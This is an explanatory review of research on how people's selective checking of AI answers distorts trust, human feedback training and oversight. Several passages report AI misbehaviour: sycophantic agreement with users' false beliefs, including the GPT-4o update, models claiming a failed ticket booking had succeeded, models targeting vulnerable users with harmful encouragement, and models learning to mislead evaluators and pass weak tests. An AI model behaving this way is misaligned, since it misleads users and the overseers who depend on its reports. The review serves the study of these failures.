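Suppose someone thinks the AI is 70% accurate, and is as sure of this as if they had seen it answer eight questions. If it then gets one wrong, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate by 0.7/9, or about 8 points, to 62%. Participants moved their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far (a ratio of 0.52), which would leave this person at 66%.

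The real shortfall may be smaller. People's answers about how they would change their minds are a rough measure of how firm their opinions are, and random error in such a measure tends to lower the estimated ratio. Biswas and colleagues got similar ratios, between 0.47 and 0.49, with looser rules for which answers to include, but changing those rules doesn't remove the random error.

Faster learning wouldn't necessarily help a user who checks unequally. If they judge the AI only by the answers they check, more checks at the same rates will bring their estimate closer to 69%, not 80%, and learning at the full Bayesian rate would only get them there sooner.

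People also carried their opinions from one task to the next. For every 10 points higher a person's estimate was at the end of one task, their first estimate for the next task was 3 to 4 points higher, although the AI's accuracy on the two tasks was unrelated. Some of this could reflect general optimism about AI, which would raise both estimates. But when the researchers left people's beliefs out of the analysis, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next estimate, which optimism can't easily explain.

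Biswas and colleagues consider this carry-over irrational, arguing that a rational person would start afresh with each new task. That standard seems too strict. The tasks involved the same AI, and a person who doesn't know how its abilities vary can reasonably take good performance on one task as weak evidence about another. The carry-over becomes a problem when the tasks differ as much as these did.

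Trust that carries over from one kind of task to another could also spread the effects of unequal checking. A tenant who uses a chatbot to improve her letters can judge most of the results herself, and may come to trust it for good reasons. If she carries some of that trust over to its answers about housing law, she will see less reason to check them, even though she is much less likely to notice when they are wrong.

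## How unequal checking enters the feedback that trains models

A user who misjudges an AI's answer usually harms only herself. But if the developer collects her judgement as feedback, the mistake can also change how the model answers other people.

Paid raters provide much of the feedback that trains models. Suppose a rater is comparing two answers about whether a landlord may charge for repainting, one yes and one no, and she believes the answer is no. If she checks neither, she will probably prefer the no. If she looks up the rule, she checks both answers at once, because only one can be right.

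Either way, the developer usually receives only her choice, with no record of what she believed or whether she looked anything up. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. The reward model scores the AI's new answers, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

If both answers repeat the rater's mistake, nothing on the screen prompts her to check. She will choose between them for other reasons, such as style, and her choice can't help the model learn the right rule.

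Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs, each with one right answer and one wrong one. They start with the wrong belief about 300 pairs. They check 20% of all pairs and always find the right answer when they do. Checking prevents 60 of the 300 wrong labels. The other 240 labels are wrong, and each favours what the rater already believed.

Random mistakes would do much less damage. If raters made 240 mistakes at random, a developer could have five people rate each pair, go with the majority and cut the wrong labels to about 93. But if all five share the same misconceptions and each independently checks 20% of pairs, adding raters makes the labels worse, because the majority will be wrong on about 283 pairs.

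The reward model reproduces this difference. A common design, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the gap between two answers' scores to the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one to the other. If raters make random mistakes 24% of the time, the right answer scores higher by ln(0.76/0.24) ≈ 1.15. If they all share a misconception and 80% don't check it, the wrong answer scores higher by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39.

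Some errors in real ratings lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found this in two sets of ratings in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. The errors therefore don't simply cancel out, but this result doesn't show that unchecked beliefs caused them.

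When answers are long, a rater can also distort the comparison by checking one more thoroughly than the other. Suppose two answers contain ten mistakes each, and the rater checks 60% of the claims in the answer that contradicts her but only 10% in the one that agrees with her. She will find about six mistakes in the first and one in the second. All seven are real, but she will probably prefer the second answer even though it is no more accurate.

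### How training enlarges the error

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on people's preferences will increase it. In their idealised model, training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

*e*^(β × gap),

where the gap is the difference in reward and β is how hard the training pushes towards higher rewards.

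Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30% of the time before training. If most raters share the belief and give agreement a lead of 1.39, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds of agreement by four, raising the rate to 63%. With β = 2, the rate rises to 87%. If the raters had made only random mistakes, training with β = 1 would have cut the rate to 12%.

Feedback can favour correction even when most raters prefer agreement, because the direction depends on the average of the log odds. One lopsided comparison can therefore outweigh several close ones. Suppose 60% of raters prefer each of nine agreeing answers to a correction, but 99% prefer the correction to a tenth. If all ten are equally common, the average still favours the correction. A few comparisons that nearly every rater checked could therefore have a large influence.

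### Ordinary users as raters

Many chatbots also let users rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. These users generally see only one answer, so when it agrees with their beliefs, there is no second answer that might make them doubt it.

In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the user checks 60% of the answers that contradict their beliefs and 10% of those that agree. The user counts every unchecked answer as right and so estimates the AI's accuracy at 91%. Suppose a new version of the model can infer the user's beliefs and changes its answer to match them in half of the cases where it would have disagreed.

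| | Original model | Model that gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user and is right | 560 | 630 |
| Agrees with the user and is wrong | 60 | 180 |
| Contradicts the user and is right | 240 | 120 |
| Contradicts the user and is wrong | 140 | 70 |
| True accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| Errors the user finds | 90 | 60 |
| Apparent accuracy | 91% | 94% |

Giving way to the user corrects 70 of the model's errors but introduces 120 new ones. The user catches only a tenth of the errors in answers that agree with them, so the new version seems better even though it makes 50 more errors. If the user presses thumbs-down for each error they find, complaints fall by a third, and a developer who compared the two versions by complaints would choose the less accurate one.

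A model that always gave way would be right 70% of the time, exactly as often as the user, and would seem 97% accurate.

Giving way can make the model more accurate. If the user were right on 900 of the questions and their errors were independent of the model's, giving way in half of the disagreements would raise the model's accuracy from 80% to 85%. But the user's feedback is more favorable whether giving way raises accuracy or lowers it.

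In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

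The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because of the positive results. It later called this the wrong decision and said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

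This is good evidence that user feedback can contribute to sycophancy in a real product, though OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It is much weaker evidence about selective checking, because users can't look up whether they deserve a compliment, and OpenAI doesn't report whether they checked the factual answers they liked.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) includes an experiment that shows the link to checking more clearly. The researchers trained a small model on feedback from simulated users, some of whom asked it to book a ticket. The booking tool always failed, but the users couldn't see this and tended to give bad feedback if the model told them. The model learned to evade the problem, sometimes by saying it had made the booking.

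A real user would eventually find out, perhaps at the airport, but only after their thumbs-up had entered the data. In another experiment, in which the model acted as a therapist, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their descriptions and encourage them in this way, while treating most others normally. Another AI model played the users, so these experiments show how such feedback can change a model's behaviour, but not how often people give it.

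### What the preference data show

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a preference for answers that agree with the user in 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a set of human ratings published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. The effect was modest, since no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points. People also favoured truthful answers.

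In a second test, crowd workers chose between an answer that corrected a misconception and one that defended it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Sharma and colleagues deliberately kept the workers from using the internet or other fact-checking tools, so the test shows how people choose when they can't check. The defences were also unusually persuasive, because each had been selected from 4,096 attempts using a preference model.

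Human ratings can't be the only cause of sycophancy, because Claude 2 already showed some sycophancy before reinforcement learning. That training then increased some forms of sycophancy but not others.

Because agreement is sometimes the right response, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used an AI grader to judge both whether the claims in a user's message were valid and how far each answer agreed with them. In tests, the grader matched human judgements about 92% of the time. They applied it to HH-RLHF and two other datasets: Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers to their own prompts, and Community Alignment, which has ratings from people in five countries.

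| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer agreed more | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both agreed equally | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer agreed less | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Lead for agreement, in points | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Lead when a factual claim was valid | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Lead when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

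People preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often, but much of this preference was for agreement with valid claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the idea that raters generally reward flattery. But they warn that a model trained on many valid claims could learn that agreement itself is rewarded, and then agree with invalid claims too.

The large lead in Chatbot Arena is for the kind of claim that is hardest to look up, such as whether someone was wrong to skip their sister's wedding. A failure to check therefore probably explains little of the lead.

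The results for high-stakes claims are also inconclusive. If people check more when the stakes are higher, and checking reduces the bias, the lead for agreement should be smaller for high-stakes claims. In HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 points for low-stakes claims to 2.9 for high-stakes ones, but in Chatbot Arena it rose from 7.8 to 16.3.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models instead of the raters. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's answer. For each one, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On about 30–40% of these prompts, the replies that agreed received a higher average reward. As their theory predicts, choosing the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

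Reward models favoured the correction on most prompts, but on a large minority they would train an AI to repeat the user's mistake. This could happen because raters shared the mistake or liked agreement, or because the reward model couldn't identify the right answer.

### Liking agreement without believing it

Shapira and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a rater might favour an answer that agrees with a user's false belief. The rater may share the belief, or may know it is false but prefer the answer because it seems more supportive. Checking can help only in the first case, because in the second the rater already knows the belief is false.

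If shared beliefs matter most, the bias should be strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the person who holds the mistaken belief is also the judge. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but don't test it. In Chatbot Arena, answers that agreed with invalid moral claims had a large lead, which fits the conjecture, but people may also have enjoyed hearing that they were in the right.

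People seem to like agreement for its own sake. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality than other answers.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave people one of four versions of the same model. In one study, 200 people discussed policies such as a four-day working week with the model. In another, 198 people got feedback on their emails. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a wrong answer, an "objective" version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

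People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one, which was already fairly sycophantic. People may object to a blunt assistant more than they enjoy a fawning one. Neither task gave people much to look up, so these results show that disagreement can lower a model's ratings even when selective checking plays little part.

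A confident tone can also win over raters, even those who have no opinion on the question. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that people preferred more assertive answers and that their overall preferences gave too little weight to factual errors. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) suggests that prolonged strain may also change which answers raters reward, whatever the user believes.

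### Can models learn to get past the checks?

Ratings could also go wrong because the model gets better at passing evaluators' checks. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write computer programs, and asked people to judge output from before and after training. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

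Training raised the rate at which people approved the models' work by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly made the work more accurate. The share of wrong answers about stories that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

The programming result is more relevant here because evaluators could check the programs by writing tests and running the code. They spent slightly longer on the programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet missed more errors. During training, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. It apparently learned to write programs that passed simple tests, which evaluators also tended to write.

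In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious faults in the training set-up. The software had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and the reward models were never given the stories. When a model can't find the right answer and the judge rewarding it can't recognise one, the model can learn little except how to sound convincing.

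When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories, used a newer model and had it reason step by step, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again, the newer model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the human evaluations. They also found that about a third of the programming problems were cut short, but didn't retrain the programming model. So the results for stories are weak evidence about ordinary training, and the programming result is a warning about weak tests that still needs a cleaner replication. They don't dispute the general risk. They note that training on users' feedback has already given real products an incentive to mislead people, but they consider feedback from paid raters different in important ways.

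### Nobody has measured beliefs and checks together

None of these studies recorded both raters' prior beliefs and whether the raters checked the answers. Wen and colleagues measured effort and tests but not prior beliefs. Sharma and colleagues analysed the beliefs in users' messages, as did Bhattacharjee and colleagues, but raters may not have shared those beliefs.

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, came closer to observing how raters work. They tracked raters' mouse movements to see what they read, and found that they reread an answer in about half of the comparisons. They most often went back to the answer they ended up choosing. That is a little surprising if people scrutinise contradicting answers harder, but raters may simply have been confirming a choice they had already made. Rereading is also scrutiny and not checking.

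*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) studies raters' beliefs about how capable the AI is, not their beliefs about the right answer.

Other research shows that raters often make factual mistakes. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a test in which researchers planted one to three factual errors in one of two long answers. Three human raters picked the more accurate answer about 77% of the time. That is close to the 76% in the example with 240 wrong labels, but the cause may be different. Few people have a firm belief about an obscure date, so many of these raters probably overlooked the error.

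The direct test described earlier for ordinary users would also work for raters if it had them choose between two answers instead of judging one. It would show how many wrong labels came from beliefs that raters hadn't checked.

### Training with fewer unchecked ratings

Developers can avoid the problem when a computer can mark the answer. Tests can check a program and a proof checker can check a proof, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone believed beforehand. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the resulting model misled people far less often. But the tests have to be thorough, and the two simple tests in their main experiment were not. A computer also can't mark most advice about a landlord or a sister's wedding.

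For other questions, developers can help raters check. Annotators for the reward-model project *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) could use search engines and other AI models. They prioritized response pairs with an objective answer, many of which an AI had already examined, and discarded pairs they couldn't decide between. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends fact-checking, expert raters and answers grounded in retrieved sources when people prefer fluent but wrong answers.

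Raters who are allowed to check answers still choose which ones to check. If the raters in the example checked 80% of pairs instead of 20%, they would produce 60 wrong labels instead of 240. Discarding undecided pairs wouldn't remove many of those 60, because a rater who is confidently wrong will still pick an answer. Help from an AI also has limits, because the AI may make the same mistake as the rater.

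Developers can replace many human ratings with ratings from an AI judge. This avoids rater fatigue, but the judge's instructions can reintroduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using judges whose scoring rules emphasised values such as empathy and social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to reward agreement. After training, the model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the rules played those values down. When the values were chosen at random, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

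AI-generated preferences don't always encourage sycophancy. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) tested a reward model trained only on such preferences, and found that choosing the replies it scored highest made feedback on poems less sycophantic. Sometimes a simple instruction also helps. Sharma and colleagues got less sycophantic results from Claude 2's preference model by inserting a request for truthful answers into the conversations it scored.

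The most direct remedy is to reduce the reward whenever the model agrees with a false belief. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* reports that penalising signs of sycophancy reduced it in practice. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the earlier example, where shared misconceptions gave agreement a lead of 1.39, that penalty is also 1.39, and the model's rate of agreement would stay at the original 30% instead of rising to 63%.

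A penalty for agreeing with the user should apply only when the user is wrong. Otherwise it would also teach the model to contradict people who are right. Someone therefore has to find out which of the users' beliefs are false, and asking raters won't work if they share those beliefs and don't check them.

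## What unequal checking does to human oversight of AI

Someone who reviews an AI's advice on contract law may have no view on most of the questions, only a belief that the AI is usually right. Evidence that the AI has made a mistake would contradict that belief.

Her own guesses don't help her decide where to look for mistakes, either. Suppose she can only guess at the 1,000 two-option questions from earlier, and the AI still gets 800 right. She will agree with the AI on about 500 questions and disagree on about 500, and the AI will be wrong on about 100 in each group.

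Overseers who can't check everything have to choose what to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes workshops in which people had to oversee an AI that graded students' tests. Most began by trying to grade every test themselves and found that they couldn't. They then proposed concentrating on tests where they expected the AI to do badly, such as those with full marks, no marks or unusual answers. This is sensible, but it relies on the overseer knowing the AI's weaknesses.

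### Twenty minutes of research per answer

Recchia and colleagues tested how well people oversee an AI when they have plenty of time to check. They hired 106 freelancers in the UK to answer 48 questions each about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of two possible answers was to be right, then read GPT-4's answer and estimated again. After about 20 minutes of researching the question online without AI tools, they gave a final estimate. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. It was right on 36 of the 48 questions.

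The researchers also gave a randomly chosen half of the participants guidance, which consisted of six questions that GPT-4 suggested researching to test its own answer. One item asked which of two Lojban sentences was the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two sentences differed by a single word, and the guidance suggested looking up both versions of that word.

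After up to 16 hours of research each, participants with guidance got 73% of the questions right and those without it got 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Had they accepted all of GPT-4's answers without checking them, they would have got 75%.

The guidance may even have done some harm. Among the 67 people in the first wave, those with guidance did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%, *p* = 0.027). For the second wave, the researchers changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer, and the difference disappeared.

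Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after reading them, and even more confident after doing their own research, even when the answers were wrong. Their research was of some use, because they moved less towards wrong answers than towards right ones. From start to finish, the odds they gave to GPT-4's answer grew by about twice as large a factor when it was right. Guidance made people move less towards right answers, but not less towards wrong ones.

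Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict GPT-4 and took this as a sign that it was right. One, who struggled to follow the legal material, wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Experts who reviewed the guidance for the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Finding nothing against an answer is some evidence for it, provided that the search might have turned something up. Suppose a participant is 75% sure of GPT-4's answer, and her research would expose 40% of its errors and never raise a false alarm. If she finds nothing, she should become

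0.75 / (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6) ≈ 83%

sure. Even an unbiased person will therefore grow more confident in the wrong answers whose errors she misses. But she will reject the other 40% of wrong answers, so her average confidence in wrong answers should fall from 75% to 50%.

Participants' average confidence in GPT-4's wrong answers rose instead of falling, which suggests that they drew stronger conclusions from their research than it supported. GPT-4 gave only 12 wrong answers, though, so the particular questions could explain some of the rise.

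Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested simple forms of help on two-option questions, and that their results are limited evidence about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. Experts might do better, and so might lay people whose questions are easier to check.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each on similar subjects. Participants had no outside sources but could question GPT-3.5 as much as they liked. Half first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

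GPT-3.5 got 75% of the questions right when the researchers asked it directly. People who questioned it without seeing the arguments got 69%, which was significantly worse. Those who had read both arguments got 73%, about the same as the model alone.

Each participant had one question that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model gave the right answer when the participant asked. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or pieced together the answer from several replies. But participants also got wrong about 100 of the other 576 questions, which GPT-3.5 had got right, and this more than cancelled the gain.

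People who had read both arguments did better on the questions GPT-3.5 got wrong. This makes showing people both sides look promising, although the researchers hadn't planned the comparison in advance.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, had reported much better results from a similar approach. They gave people four-option exam questions, many of which needed specialist knowledge, and an unreliable chatbot to help. Participants got 57% right on their own and 75% when working with the chatbot. The chatbot alone got 57% when asked directly and 66% with the best prompting method.

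People also did better with the model in a reading test that gave them five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story. They scored 77% with the model's help and 49% alone, while the model scored 67% at its best. Each task had only four participants after the researchers excluded one from each group who had done unusually well without help. Participants also learned the right answer after each question, which real overseers often can't do.

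Bowman and colleagues describe how participants cross-examined the model, for example by asking about each option separately. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and suggest a simpler explanation for the exam results, which is that participants may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong, and they did best when they sent none.

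The message counts are weak evidence on their own, because a hard question would naturally produce both a longer conversation and a wrong answer. But some simple arithmetic supports the explanation. Someone who knows the answers to 43% of four-option questions, and guesses the rest, will get about 57% right. If she instead accepts the model's answer whenever she doesn't know, and the model is right on 57% of those questions, she will get

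0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 75%.

This matches the result without assuming that anyone caught an error by questioning the model. The match is partly luck, since the model probably did worse on the questions people found hard, but it shows that simple deference could explain much of the result.

The strategy can't explain the reading results, because participants hadn't had time to read the story and so didn't know the answers. On this task, conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy. Participants often checked the model's answers by asking for a quotation and looking for it in the story.

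Deferring to an AI works less well as questions get harder, because an overseer who defers catches an error only when she already knows the answer. Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 questions right. An overseer who knows the answers to 430 of them will catch about 43 of the 100 errors. If the questions are harder and she knows only 50 of the answers, she will catch about five errors and accept the other 95.

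Together, she and the AI would still get more than 90% right, so a developer who looked only at their combined score might think the oversight was working, even though the AI could do almost as well without her. Training the AI on her corrections can also make the problem worse, because the AI will make fewer of the errors she can recognise, and a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones she can't.

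Google DeepMind describes a similar danger in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). Raters who see an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, in which case having a human in the loop would achieve nothing.

### Confirmation bias, automation bias or lack of knowledge?

Recchia and colleagues attribute participants' growing confidence in wrong answers to confirmation bias. In their view, participants came to believe GPT-4's answer and then favoured evidence that supported it. But everyone in the randomised experiment saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research, so the experiment can't show what they would have concluded without it. The researchers also recruited ten people who worked without AI, but that is too few for a reliable comparison.

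Automation bias would produce much the same behaviour. A third possibility is that participants didn't know enough law or surgery to recognise contrary evidence.

Lack of knowledge or interest probably contributes a good deal to automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. The four that didn't all tested experts on tasks that suited their work. Five of the nine that did used online workers who had no stake in the task, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. But experts can show the bias too, as did the doctors who gave up correct diagnoses.

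The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels. They were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

Whether people defer more to an AI or to a human can depend on what they have heard about the adviser's training. In the national-security experiment reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), participants who were told that their adviser had been extensively tested and trained switched to the advice more often when it came from a human analyst than when it came from an AI. Among those told that the adviser was still in training, the AI had more influence.

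An experiment could separate the three explanations by randomly varying what people see before they do their research. Some would see an answer suggested by an AI, and others the same answer suggested by a human with the same record of accuracy. A third group would hear that a coin toss had picked the answer for them to examine first, and a fourth would see no suggestion. Both experts and lay people would need to take part.

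| Main cause | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Confirmation bias | Research makes people surer of any wrong suggestion, even one picked by a coin toss |
| Automation bias | People become surer of the AI's wrong answers than of a human's |
| Lack of knowledge | Lay people make the same mistakes without a suggestion, and experts mostly avoid them |

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) already uses part of this design. Participants identified aircraft in ten scenarios and then saw a recommendation. The researchers varied whether it came from an AI or a human analyst, how extensively the adviser had been tested, and whether the recommendation was right. A control group saw no recommendation. But participants could only confirm or change their first answer, so a study of how people check would need to add a step where they could do research.

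### Hearing both sides

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed "debate", in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. This is meant to give each system a reason to expose the other's mistakes, including ones the judge wouldn't have looked for. Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI adviser argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday oversight is more like consultancy, because a person typically has one model's answer to accept or reject.

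*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on 68 Americans with strong beliefs about COVID-19, 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. They judged whether factual claims about the disease were true before and after three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, which could cite sources. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream and sceptical judges both improved by about seven percentage points after debates. The single adviser made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate.

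The results for the single adviser also show what its agreement did:

| Single adviser | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the judge, both right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Agreed with the judge, both wrong | 90 | 18.9% |
| Disagreed, adviser right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Disagreed, adviser wrong | 140 | 49.3% |

When the judge started with the wrong answer, an adviser who disagreed corrected the judge about three-quarters of the time. When the adviser agreed, the judge kept the wrong answer about four-fifths of the time. The second result is another example of false confirmation, this time in a setting where the judge could ask the adviser questions.

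Rahman and colleagues write that judges often resisted when the adviser disagreed with them, but switched to the adviser's answer in about 60% of disagreements. The bigger problem was switching too readily when the adviser was wrong. In those cases, judges gave up a correct answer about half the time.

Debate helped mainly by keeping judges from abandoning correct answers. Among judges who began with low confidence in a correct answer, 12% abandoned it after a debate, compared with 41% after hearing a single adviser. Among those who began with high confidence, the figures were 13% and 27%. Debate was not significantly better at correcting answers that were wrong from the start.

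The comparison also depends on how often the single adviser is wrong, which was about half the time by design. If judges responded to right and wrong advice at the rates in the table, an adviser who was right 70% of the time would bring their accuracy to about 70%, the same as debate. An adviser who was right 90% of the time would bring it to 79%, but judges would still be right in only 38% of the cases where the adviser was wrong.

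A stricter test would let the single adviser argue for whichever answer it thought was right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model used this way.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on subjects few of them knew well. Participants first chose between two general claims, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had existed or that they never had. They then chose between two specific claims on the same subject, once before and once after reading a debate or questioning a single adviser. Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Each person judged one question, and the researchers told them not to consult outside sources.

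| | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, mistaken general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Single adviser, correct general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| Single adviser, mistaken general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

Overall, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, as 19 people switched from wrong to right and only four from right to wrong. With a single adviser, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one. Yet people's average confidence rose more with the adviser, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, than with debate, from 58 to 68.

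The debate group's improvement is statistically significant, but the group started worse than chance. Its final score of 57.6% isn't clearly better than a coin toss, and its nine-point lead over the single-adviser group could also be due to chance. Another 127 people who read debates before discussing them in groups also improved, from 52% to 63%, but that gain wasn't significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

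Carro and colleagues tested five commercial models as judges without telling them what to believe, and debate significantly improved only one of them. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) suggest when debate works. They had one model solve coding and logic problems, another criticise its solutions, and a weaker model judge whether the solutions were correct. For comparison, a single adviser defended its own solution, which is a fairer test than making it argue for a wrong one.

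A second opinion can prompt a check or replace one. Criticism improved the judgements in three of five combinations of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right from wrong, and the judge did much less checking of its own after reading the criticism. Similarly, people clicked on fewer links when they saw a diagram of an AI's uncertainty.

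### Giving raters evidence without a verdict

The judges in the human debate experiments had to rely mainly on what the AI told them. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied raters who could also do their own research when deciding whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker got 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences right, while individual raters got 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, it got only 60.5% right, while the raters' majority verdict got 71.3%.

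The researchers then showed groups of raters different parts of the AI's work on these difficult sentences. Raters who saw its search results and quotations, but not its conclusions, did better than unassisted raters when the AI's verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3%) and no worse when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw its reasoning and verdict scored about 85% when the verdict was right, but did significantly worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong.

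Another group of raters saw two full reports arguing for opposite verdicts, which is a short form of debate. Seeing both reports made no significant difference, whether the AI was right or wrong. These raters had at least twice as much to read as anyone else, and they may have ignored most of it.

Jain and colleagues got the best results by dividing the work. The AI judged the sentences it was confident about, and raters with search results and quotations judged the other 280. Together they got 91.3% right, compared with 89.3% when the raters had no help and 87.7% for the AI alone.

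Practice may explain some of the assisted raters' advantage, because they worked later and many had taken part before. In a further round, unassisted raters' accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and dividing the work without giving raters any help got 90.3% right. The search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference. Showing raters the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now made them less accurate overall on the difficult sentences.

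Dividing the work by the AI's confidence is itself a form of unequal checking. The published figures imply that the best combination still got about 170 sentences wrong. The AI had judged about 125 of them confidently, so no rater would have looked at them.

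## Ways to make checking less one-sided

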